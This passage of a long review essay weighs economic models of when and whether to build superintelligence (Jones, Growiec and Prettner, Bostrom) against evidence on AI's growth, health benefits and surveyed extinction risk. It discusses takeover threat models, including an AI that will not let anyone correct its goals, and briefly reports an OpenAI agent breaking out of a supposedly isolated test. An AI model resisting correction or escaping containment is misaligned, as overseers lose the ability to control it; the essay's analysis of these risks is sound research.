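This is a weak basis for accepting a 90 percent chance of extinction. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow permanently faster, and the planner adds up the utility of all the extra people. In Jones's second example, the same number of people are born each year and each lives for a fixed time, so doubling life expectancy only doubles the population, and the cutoff without discounting is 50 percent. Both examples use the impersonal view, as Bostrom's main calculation did in 2003.

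### What happens during a pause

Jones acknowledged that the analysis left out investment in AI safety, and that waiting might be best while the risk was still falling. His second model allows only two options, using AI now or never using it, whereas Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares possible launch dates.

Tom Houlden (2024) extended *The A.I. Dilemma* for readers of an effective altruism forum, adding two things its first model lacked. One was ordinary growth of 2 percent a year whenever the AI is off, which gives a society less reason to risk using AI. In the case with almost logarithmic utility, 10 percent growth with AI and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, this change cut the best period of use from 37 years to 15 and the total risk of extinction from about 31 percent to 14 percent.

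The other addition was a pause that makes AI safer. Houlden assumed that AI would bring 30 percent growth and that a six-month pause would lower its yearly risk from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause raised welfare, by as much as 3.27 percent, only if utility flattened slowly and either the planner discounted the future very little or the pause achieved the larger reduction. In the other cases, the pause lowered welfare.

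Houlden then let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the risk falling by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. In most of the original results, the best choice was no pause at all. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code. The program had searched only nearby policies and missed better ones farther away. With the corrected code, a pause was worthwhile in more cases.

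Even the corrected model assumes that waiting makes AI safer. Houlden points out that a pause probably wouldn't make AI safer without investment in safety research, and doesn't settle how much a planner should invest.

### Slow adoption when mistakes are permanent

A pause can also be useful because it gives people time to find out how dangerous a technology is. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models this with an economy that can adopt a new technology one sector at a time. The technology improves faster than the old one, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back. Their example is schools that can't get rid of chatbots after learning that chatbots harm students.

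Every year without a disaster is mildly good news. In their numerical example, the initial probability that the technology is disastrous is 20 percent, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to appear on average. By Bayes' rule, 20 quiet years reduce the probability to about 8 percent, and 40 quiet years reduce it to about 3 percent. A sector should adopt once

extra output now > μ × λ × η × (value lost if the sector is stuck).

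Here μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly chance that an existing danger becomes known, and η is the probability that the sector can't switch back. The example sets λ at 5 percent and η at one half, with yearly damage of one to five times a sector's output. It compares two technologies that grow by 2.6 and 3.8 percent a year, while the old technology grows by 2 percent.

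| Growth of the new technology | Safest sectors adopt | Most dangerous sectors adopt |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | after about 18 years | after about 43 years |
| 3.8% a year | after about 9 years | after about 59 years |

The better technology therefore reaches the safest sectors sooner but takes longer to spread through the whole economy. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for the delay. First, a more powerful technology would do more harm in a sector that can't stop using it. Second, when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so waiting a few years loses little of their total value.

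This is an economic version of Russell and Norvig's claim that harm grows with capability, but Acemoglu and Lensman assume the connection without testing it. The result reverses when the possible damage in a sector is smaller than the technology's output there, so that faster growth speeds up adoption.

They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how many sectors use the technology. If people could learn only by using it, some early experiments would be worthwhile. The harms they have in mind include disinformation, unemployment and cyberattacks, which people could survive and learn from. Nobody would be left to learn from an extinction, although smaller accidents might give some warning.

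Private firms in the model adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on using the technology can slow them down, but a single tax rate for all sectors may not be enough. If the sectors that could do society the most harm are also the ones whose owners would suffer least, those sectors will still adopt first. A social media company, for instance, might profit from disinformation that damages democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that temporarily barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology can help in such cases.

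### What safety would be worth

In 2025 Jones turned from whether to use AI to how much to spend on making it safer. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* begins with Covid-19. The pandemic carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, and the United States lost nearly 4 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP), the country's yearly output, as people limited their activities to avoid infection. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. Jones warns that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount, so the comparison shows only what people were once willing to give up.

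The main argument uses the value of about $10 million that US agencies put on a life when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). The calculation leaves out future generations, so even people who care only about themselves and others now alive would have reason to pay to avoid such a risk.

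How much they should spend also depends on how well the spending reduces the risk. In the baseline case, Jones assumes that AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction in ten years' time, that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. From these assumptions, Jones calculated that the best policy was to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade.

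Since nobody knows the real values, Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen ones, including a risk between 0 and 2 percent. Spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was best in 65 percent of them, and the best amount averaged 8.1 percent across all simulations. In 33 percent of them the best amount was nothing, usually because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. When Jones also gave future people a modest weight, the share of simulations in which spending at least 1 percent was best rose to 84 percent.

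These results seem too high given Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years totals about 1.6 years of GDP. Yet Jones calculates that removing the entire 1 percent risk would be worth only about 1.2 years of GDP, and this spending would remove just a third of it. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the drafts of January and March 2025, which measure spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years. When both are measured in years, the first dollar of spending in the baseline case yields only about 40 cents of benefit, so the best amount to spend is zero.

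With consistent units and Jones's other baseline assumptions, spending to reduce the risk becomes worthwhile when the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent, and a 5 percent risk justifies spending about 8 percent of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. Giving weight to future people, as Jones did in the second set of simulations, would also make some spending worthwhile at a risk of 1 percent. But the claim that spending at least 1 percent of GDP is justified in most scenarios, even when the risk is below 2 percent and only living people count, looks doubtful.

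### A planner who accepts almost no risk

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, economists in Warsaw and Vienna, reached much stricter conclusions in *The Economics of p(doom)*, first circulated in 2025. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. In the revised version, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider an AI that takes over the world's important decisions and raises growth from 1.75 percent a year to 30 percent. Extinction can come immediately, because the AI has the wrong goals, or decades later, because it starts with acceptable goals but won't let anyone correct them when circumstances change.

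In their preferred case, with a risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent, the planner accepts an immediate risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28 percent. If extinction is certain but delayed, the planner goes ahead only if it is at least 196 years away. If the yearly risk of extinction keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never goes ahead.

As in Jones's work, the result depends heavily on risk aversion. With logarithmic utility, Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts up to a 45 percent risk of immediate extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, the cutoff is about 0.001 percent, compared with Jones's 4.9 percent for the same risk aversion.

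Most of that gap comes from the value of a year of life. Jones sets it at six years of consumption, to match what people pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at the lowest consumption on which a person can survive. The results in their preferred case imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum and already have more than 99 percent of the highest possible utility, so AI could add very little. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or roughly $17 million at Jones's figure for average consumption, compared with Jones's $250,000.

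If a year of life is worth six years of consumption and everything else stays the same, the cutoff rises from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. The very low figure therefore results from where Growiec and Prettner placed the minimum, and is not good evidence that ordinary attitudes to risk rule out advanced AI.

They also estimated what people would pay for safety. With logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. The planner would give up this much because the economy grows by 30 percent a year. After eight years, the remaining eighth would be worth more than all of today's consumption. The figure reflects how valuable a safe AI boom would be, and is a poor guide to how much people could afford to spend on safety research now.

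### Extinction as a large number of deaths

All these calculations depend on the probability that AI would cause extinction, and the evidence for that probability is a separate question. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones's papers assume a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people. If it might not, the risk is the probability of wrong goals multiplied by the probability that they lead to extinction. For example, if the chance of wrong goals is 10 percent and the chance that they lead to extinction is 50 percent, the risk is 5 percent. The cutoffs for acceptable risk stay the same, but the risk from a given AI is more likely to fall below them.

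A deeper problem is that Jones treats extinction as the sum of individual deaths. The model gives equal weight to 10 percent of the population dying and a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, because each person's chance of dying is the same. With 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 800 million either way, but in the first case 7.2 billion people survive and can have children and rebuild. Jones says that many people would consider the second case worse, and that accounting for this could lower the cutoffs.

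The philosopher Derek Parfit made a related argument, which the Future of Life Institute's *the psychology of existential risk* (2019) recounts. He compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war ends humanity's future. He expected most people to disagree.

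*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) gives an economic reason to distinguish individual death from extinction. People can partly insure against their own death by having children who outlive them, but they can't insure against extinction that way. The paper also argues that people who take extinction seriously become more impatient, since the future they would be saving for may never come, and so have less incentive to prevent it. If so, observed discount rates may already include some fear of extinction, and a planner who uses them gives less weight to the future that safety spending would protect.

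Jones's models and Growiec and Prettner's also have a single planner who decides for everyone and can stop when the risk gets too high. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares such a planner with rivals racing to build advanced AI. The planner waits to launch until the expected gain to everyone exceeds the expected loss from ruin. A competitor who expects a less careful rival to launch anyway has a reason to launch first, and the developers who worry most that their rivals will be careless have the strongest reason to race. Competitors could therefore take more risk than Jones's cutoff allows, even if they all accept it as correct.

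## 2026: whether to build superintelligence now, later or never

In a February 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom examined how long people should wait for AI to become safer, which Jones's risk cutoffs do not show. Unlike "Astronomical Waste", the paper takes the person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist, and leaves the impersonal view for later work.

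Russell and others have compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that people can stay safe by refusing to play roulette, but without superintelligence about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die. He instead compares humanity to a heart patient considering bypass surgery. The operation could kill the patient immediately, but without it the disease soon will. Waiting for a better surgeon might still be wise if the wait is short enough.

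### Where the 97 percent comes from

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that a superintelligence with the right goals would help develop rejuvenation treatments, and that these would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 percent of such people die each year, so the average remaining life would be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If launching the superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

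(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any x below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If the treatments added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent.

Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, where he said in replies to readers that calling a 97 percent risk "acceptable" on this basis could be highly misleading. The calculation shows only that life expectancy would rise. It leaves out how the benefits are distributed and gives a person's thousandth year the same weight as the fiftieth.

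### How long to wait for a safer launch

In the paper's next model, safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. Meanwhile, people keep dying at a rate of about 1 in 40 a year. Waiting longer is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk outweighs the chance of dying first and missing a successful launch. The two balance when

risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

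Here m₀ is the death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, r is about 0.105, and the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 19 percent. The table gives the best delay for several starting risks.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is at or below | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
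|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years in place of 31.4, but a reader noticed that its own formula gives 31.4.)

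Both very fast and very slow progress in reducing the risk favor an earlier launch. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent. If it falls by 90 percent a year, less than two years of waiting removes nearly all of it. If it falls by 1 percent a year, a decade of waiting lowers it only to about 45 percent, and more than a fifth of the people now alive die in the meantime. The case for a long wait is strongest between these extremes, when progress is fast enough to be worth waiting for but too slow to remove most of the risk quickly.

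### What lengthens or shortens the wait

These figures value a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. At a discount rate of 3 percent, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today, and the 40 years a person would ordinarily expect are worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk for launching now rather than never therefore drops from 97 percent to 44 percent. Bostrom writes that such adjustments do not overturn the basic result. That is fair for the delays when safety improves quickly, but the 97 percent figure depends on not discounting future years.

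A better life after launch favors launching earlier, because waiting postpones it. If life would be twice as good, the cutoff rises to 72 percent. But even if life after launch were infinitely good, and the risk were falling by 10 percent a year, an immediate launch would be best only if the risk were already below about 34 percent. Above that, waiting would improve people's chances of reaching that life. When the gain in quality is large enough, discounting also starts to favor an earlier launch, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

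Bostrom then accounts for extra years being worth less as a life gets longer. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them at once. Using estimates from health economics, he values a lifespan at its length raised to the power 0.74. Doubling a lifespan then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would risk immediate death to double theirs only if the chance of dying were below about 40 percent.

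The next table adds these changes one after another, with the risk falling by 10 percent a year.

| Assumptions | Best delay, starting risk 20% | Best delay, starting risk 50% | Risk left at launch, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Add 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Add life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years | 25% |
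| Add diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 21% |

The best launch date also differs from person to person. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the basic formula gives a delay of about four months for someone who expects to live 10 more years and nearly 13 years for someone who expects to live 60. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favors an earlier launch, because sick and old people cannot wait, and poor people have less to lose and more to gain.

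If a life is complete at about 70 and further years add little, young people have the most to lose and the best launch date moves later. Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

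### Approaching quickly, then pausing

Safety research may speed up once a superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and use its abilities in their work, instead of studying only its weaker predecessors. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* therefore assumes a burst of progress at that point, with the risk falling at a rate of 70 percent a year for 3.6 months, then 25 percent a year for another year, and more slowly after that.

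In one scenario, the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. Those five years remove 23 percent of the starting risk, while the first 3.6 months with the finished system remove 30 percent of the rest. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best pause after the system is ready lasts 1.3 years, and the risk at launch is about 20 percent. If people could have the system immediately, they would do best to take it and pause for the same 1.3 years, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would launch five years sooner, at a risk of about 26 percent.

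The advice depends heavily on the burst, which is assumed rather than measured. It also requires people to keep a finished superintelligence under control while they study it. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent far less capable than a superintelligence broke out of a supposedly isolated test.

Tests during the pause could help people decide when to end it. Bostrom models a weak test that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe passes four times out of five. The best policy is to launch sooner after passes and later after failures. In one scenario, this lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. Testing brings neither the lower risk nor the shorter wait if the people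 in charge ignore the results.

### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause might be worse than none. If it comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause when it matters. Work might move to secret programs or less careful countries, and an exemption for national security could move it into the military. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI could advance explosively when it ends. A worldwide ban strict enough to prevent all this might require oppressive surveillance. It might also never end, because the people with the power to lift it might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer.

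For these reasons, Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause and use up its lead on extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates current leads at a few months, much shorter than the 1.3-year pause in the example. A pause longer than the lead would need an agreement between companies or governments, which would bring more of the dangers he lists.

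The list gives no probabilities for these dangers, and the timing models leave them out. As a LessWrong reader objected, several items describe a pause that fails to stop development, which is no reason to think development would be safer without a pause. These items are better reasons to design a pause carefully than to reject one.

### The case for a ban

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who works with him at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want governments to stop progress toward superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. They argue that developers can't choose the goals AI systems acquire in training, that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would defeat humanity, and that nobody would get a second try. They consider disaster almost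 certain with anything like present methods. According to Bostrom, they would set no end date for the ban but seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, perhaps after genetic engineering has produced people intelligent enough to do it safely.

Bostrom answers that one could equally say that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone dies. This is true of everyone now alive, but their children and grandchildren would ordinarily outlive them.

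Much of the disagreement is about facts. If the risk is 99 percent and never falls, the best choice is never to launch, even in Bostrom's basic model. If it falls by 0.1 percent a year, the best delay is 58 years, or 825 years with 3 percent discounting. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate of the danger and expects slow progress can therefore support a very long ban while caring only about people alive today. Yudkowsky and Soares's plan also assumes that progress could be slow now and much faster once more capable people are working on the problem, whereas Bostrom assumes steady rates of progress.

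### Who gets the long lives

An average can rise even when most people lose. Suppose only one person in ten receives the rejuvenation treatments. Average life expectancy after a successful launch is then 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, and the cutoff is still 77 percent. But the other nine in ten gain no extra years, so any added risk of death only makes them worse off.

A footnote in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* allows the risk to be read as the expected share of the population that dies, which makes the problem more obvious. A LessWrong reader pointed out that the first model would then also favor a launch certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each, since that averages 42 years per person (0.03 × 1,400). The reader called this horrible and argued that Bostrom's gamble is even worse for anyone who cares about the future, because it could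 leave no survivors to rebuild.

Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, even when the numbers are the same, and that many people object to such unequal outcomes. These are good reasons to reject the reader's plan, but they also show that a higher average lifespan isn't enough to justify launching superintelligence.

The averages also depend on superintelligence ending aging. A ten-year delay in the treatments would by itself lower the cutoff only from 97 to 96 percent. The possibility that they never arrive matters much more, since the cutoff for a gain of 20 years is 33 percent. Bostrom said he had picked the 1,400-year figure somewhat arbitrarily, as an illustration.

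Other readers asked why the paper did not estimate the chance that ordinary medicine would extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that this would justify a slower approach, but noted that progress in longevity medicine had been slow. The paper does model how a lower death rate would affect timing. In the five-year scenario, a drop to 1 in 1,400 before launch would lengthen the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years. But without an estimate of how likely such a drop is, nobody can say how much longer to wait because of it.

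Death is also the worst outcome in the models, but some readers feared a future in which a few powerful people control the superintelligence and oppress everyone else. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as the years after success would be good, the 97 percent cutoff would fall to 49 percent.

### What people want besides a long life

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people also want their children to be happy, the world to continue and their surroundings to make sense to them. Kulveit argued that a planner in the surgery comparison who counts only healthy years has taken over a decision that should be the patient's.

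Bostrom replied that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and younger people an earlier one for their parents'. He thought the wish for the world to continue belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk. This second point is less convincing, because the people who have this wish are alive now, and a person-affecting view can count it among their interests. How strongly people feel it is disputed. One commenter cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked directly did not consider human extinction uniquely bad.

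In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wrote that he would require the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched a superintelligence. He found it shockingly elitist that Bostrom didn't mention consent at all. Bostrom had told Kulveit that an analysis can inform a choice regardless of who makes it.

Häggström also called the paper's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom promote a rapid launch and then, if challenged, say he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom said on LessWrong that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it worth working out what each part of a complicated ethics implies. The paper supports both readings. It says its analysis does not by itself justify any policy, but it also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without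 limiting that claim to one moral view.

### The same numbers with future people included

One LessWrong reader tested how much the answer depends on leaving out future generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, people who care only about their own lifespans should wait eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for future generations, they could wait 11 years.

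On the impersonal view, the main aim is for humanity to survive, so the main drawback of waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cites an earlier model of this trade-off, in which the best time to launch is when the risk from launching has fallen to h ÷ (h + r). Here h is the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, and r is the yearly rate at which the risk from launching falls. If h is 0.1 percent, the best wait is about 29 years.

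| What people care about | Delay | Risk at launch | People now alive who die before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own lifespans | 8 months | 19% | 2% |
| Their own lifespans, minus a tenth given up for future generations | 11 years | 6% | 24% |
| Humanity's survival | 29 years | 0.9% | 52% |

The longest delay would reduce the risk of extinction at launch by a factor of about 20, but more than half of the people alive today would die before seeing the benefits. Even from an impersonal perspective, a delay of decades is not always best. If other dangers carried a 1 percent risk of extinction each year, the best delay would be only about 8 years.

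## From 2023: what is known about the numbers being weighed

Jones and Bostrom mostly chose illustrative figures for growth, lifespans and the risk of extinction. By late 2026, researchers had measured some of the smaller, nearer-term benefits of AI. They knew much less about the effects of far more powerful AI, which matter most in Jones's and Bostrom's models.

### Growth

Economists' forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differ more than tenfold. ICLE's *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) explains how Daron Acemoglu reached one of the lowest. He used Hulten's theorem, under which the gain to the whole economy when some tasks become cheaper is roughly those tasks' share of GDP multiplied by the average saving. Acemoglu estimated that within ten years firms would profitably use AI for tasks worth about 4.6 percent of GDP and save about 14.4 percent on them. Multiplying the two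 gives a gain of 0.66 percent over the whole decade in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and equipment. The method counts only existing tasks done more cheaply, so it leaves out new products and scientific discoveries.

Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, projected productivity gains of up to 0.9 percentage points a year across 65 US industries. Over ten years that compounds to about 9 percent, or 14 times Acemoglu's figure. Economists at the Canadian bank BMO report that most private-sector estimates of the gain in labor productivity (output per unit of work) lie between 0.1 and 0.3 points a year. Anthropic's researchers first estimated 1.8 points, then lowered their estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 in early 2026.

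US labor productivity has been growing faster. The economist Chad Syverson, writing for the policy research group EIG (2026), considers a lasting rise from 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year, which would shorten the time it takes output per hour to double from about 47 years to about 32. But the acceleration began when investment in AI was still small and many people were changing jobs and starting businesses. Syverson thinks AI becomes a more plausible explanation the longer the acceleration lasts.

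Other data suggest that little of the increase comes from better technology. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure of total factor productivity that removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder. This measure grew by 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026, while labor productivity grew by about 2.5 percent. Tighter immigration policy may also have raised average labor productivity by removing workers from less productive industries such as farming, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*.

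None of this rules out a large effect later. Firms adopting a major new technology first spend time and money on retraining and reorganizing, which can lower measured productivity before the technology raises it. Heavy spending on computers showed little effect on productivity for years. Federal Reserve researchers quoted by Fortune (2026) warn that a boom usually becomes obvious only in hindsight.

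The share of US workers who use generative AI on the job rose from 31 to 41 percent in the year to November 2025, according to estimates by Alex Bick, a Federal Reserve researcher in St. Louis, and several co-authors, cited in The Nightly. To work out how this affects productivity, economists also need to know how intensively workers use AI and how much it improves their output on each task.

AI's effect on research is easier to see. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that on October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had made progress in mathematics, published a collection of manuscripts with the announcement and mentioned future releases. Mathematics suits AI unusually well, since a computer can check a proof and nobody has to reorganize a business to use AI for it.

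AI research has also sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the evaluators spent 11 weeks on the work and interviewed about 15 employees. They tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

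The evidence for that doubling is hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Faster progress on tasks with clear answers might also add little to ordinary work. Even so, the result surprised informed observers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress that year to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast.

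Such effects have become harder to measure as people have come to rely on AI. In February, METR (2026) reported that its trial of AI coding tools was probably understating the benefit, because 30 to 50 percent of developers were holding back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

### Health

The strongest evidence of a medical benefit comes from breast screening in Sweden. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual reading of their X-rays by two radiologists or to a reading supported by AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews its results:

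| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. Cancers that appear between screenings matter because screening missed them or they grew quickly. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and their colleagues designed this part of the trial to show that AI did no worse on these cancers, and it succeeded (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026). The rate of these cancers was 12 percent lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so chance could explain the difference.

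AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. The other extra cancers might have turned up at a later screening or never caused harm. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thinks most were worth finding because they were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. The trial did not measure how many women died of breast cancer, so nobody yet knows whether AI saved lives.

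In a trial with 685 colonoscopy patients, AI raised the share in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. But using AI may make doctors worse at finding adenomas without it. In another study, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients before they started using AI, and in 22.4 percent when they worked without it after getting used to it. That study had no control group, so something else may have caused the fall.

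AI has helped less with open-ended diagnosis. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on written cases and doctors without it scored 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. A model can therefore be very good at a task without making its users much better at it.

New drugs could bring larger benefits. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, tested rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. AI helped choose both the protein the drug blocks and the drug molecule itself. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 milliliters of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. Each group had only about 18 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is further along. The drug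 company Takeda reported in December 2025 that the pill had worked better than a placebo in two large late-stage trials. The pill's inventors used physics simulations as well as machine learning, so people disagree about whether AI designed it.

These are useful advances, but they are very far from the halved death rate in Jones's model or the 1,400-year lives in Bostrom's.

### The probability of catastrophe

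The largest well-known survey of AI researchers on this subject, conducted in 2023, included 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that answers to the survey's most general question had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, with the middle 90 percent of answers running from 0 to 70 percent. A minority of very high answers pulls up the mean, so it can be true both that the typical researcher says 5 percent and that the average answer is 16 percent.

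The organizers assigned different wordings at random, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains. One version covered extinction or similar disempowerment from AI in general. Another covered only cases where people fail to control AI, which should be less likely because it excludes other causes. The median answer to the narrower question was twice the median answer to the broader one.

| Who answered | Event | Median | Mean |
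|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people cannot control AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Domain experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | – |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | – |

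The last two rows come from a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars. They exchanged arguments with the experts for months, and the two groups' estimates still differed by about a factor of eight.

More recent surveys haven't narrowed the range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 percent among the audience at a Harvard debate, on a question adapted from the 2023 survey. But these people had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, the question had an added note about "unimpeded" development, and they picked from ranges instead of writing a number. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in another new survey favored slowing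 or stopping frontier AI. People with quite different estimates of the risk could share that policy view.

Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 question in November 2026. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. This agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because the models were trained on much the same human writing. Surveys, experts or forecasters came up in 18 percent of their explanations.

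Individual estimates often have different deadlines and conditions. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, put the risk of extinction at more than 10 percent within a decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* also cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who gave about 50 percent with no deadline, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly gave 70 percent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If the risk is the same each year, 10 percent in a decade is about 1 percent a year and 70 percent in three years is about 33 percent a year. Definitions vary too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which lists estimates from below 0.01 percent to 99.9 percent, notes that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent loss of power or something broader.

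### Why nobody can calibrate these estimates

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes. That is possible for daily weather forecasts but not for forecasts of human extinction, which has never happened and would leave nobody to check them.

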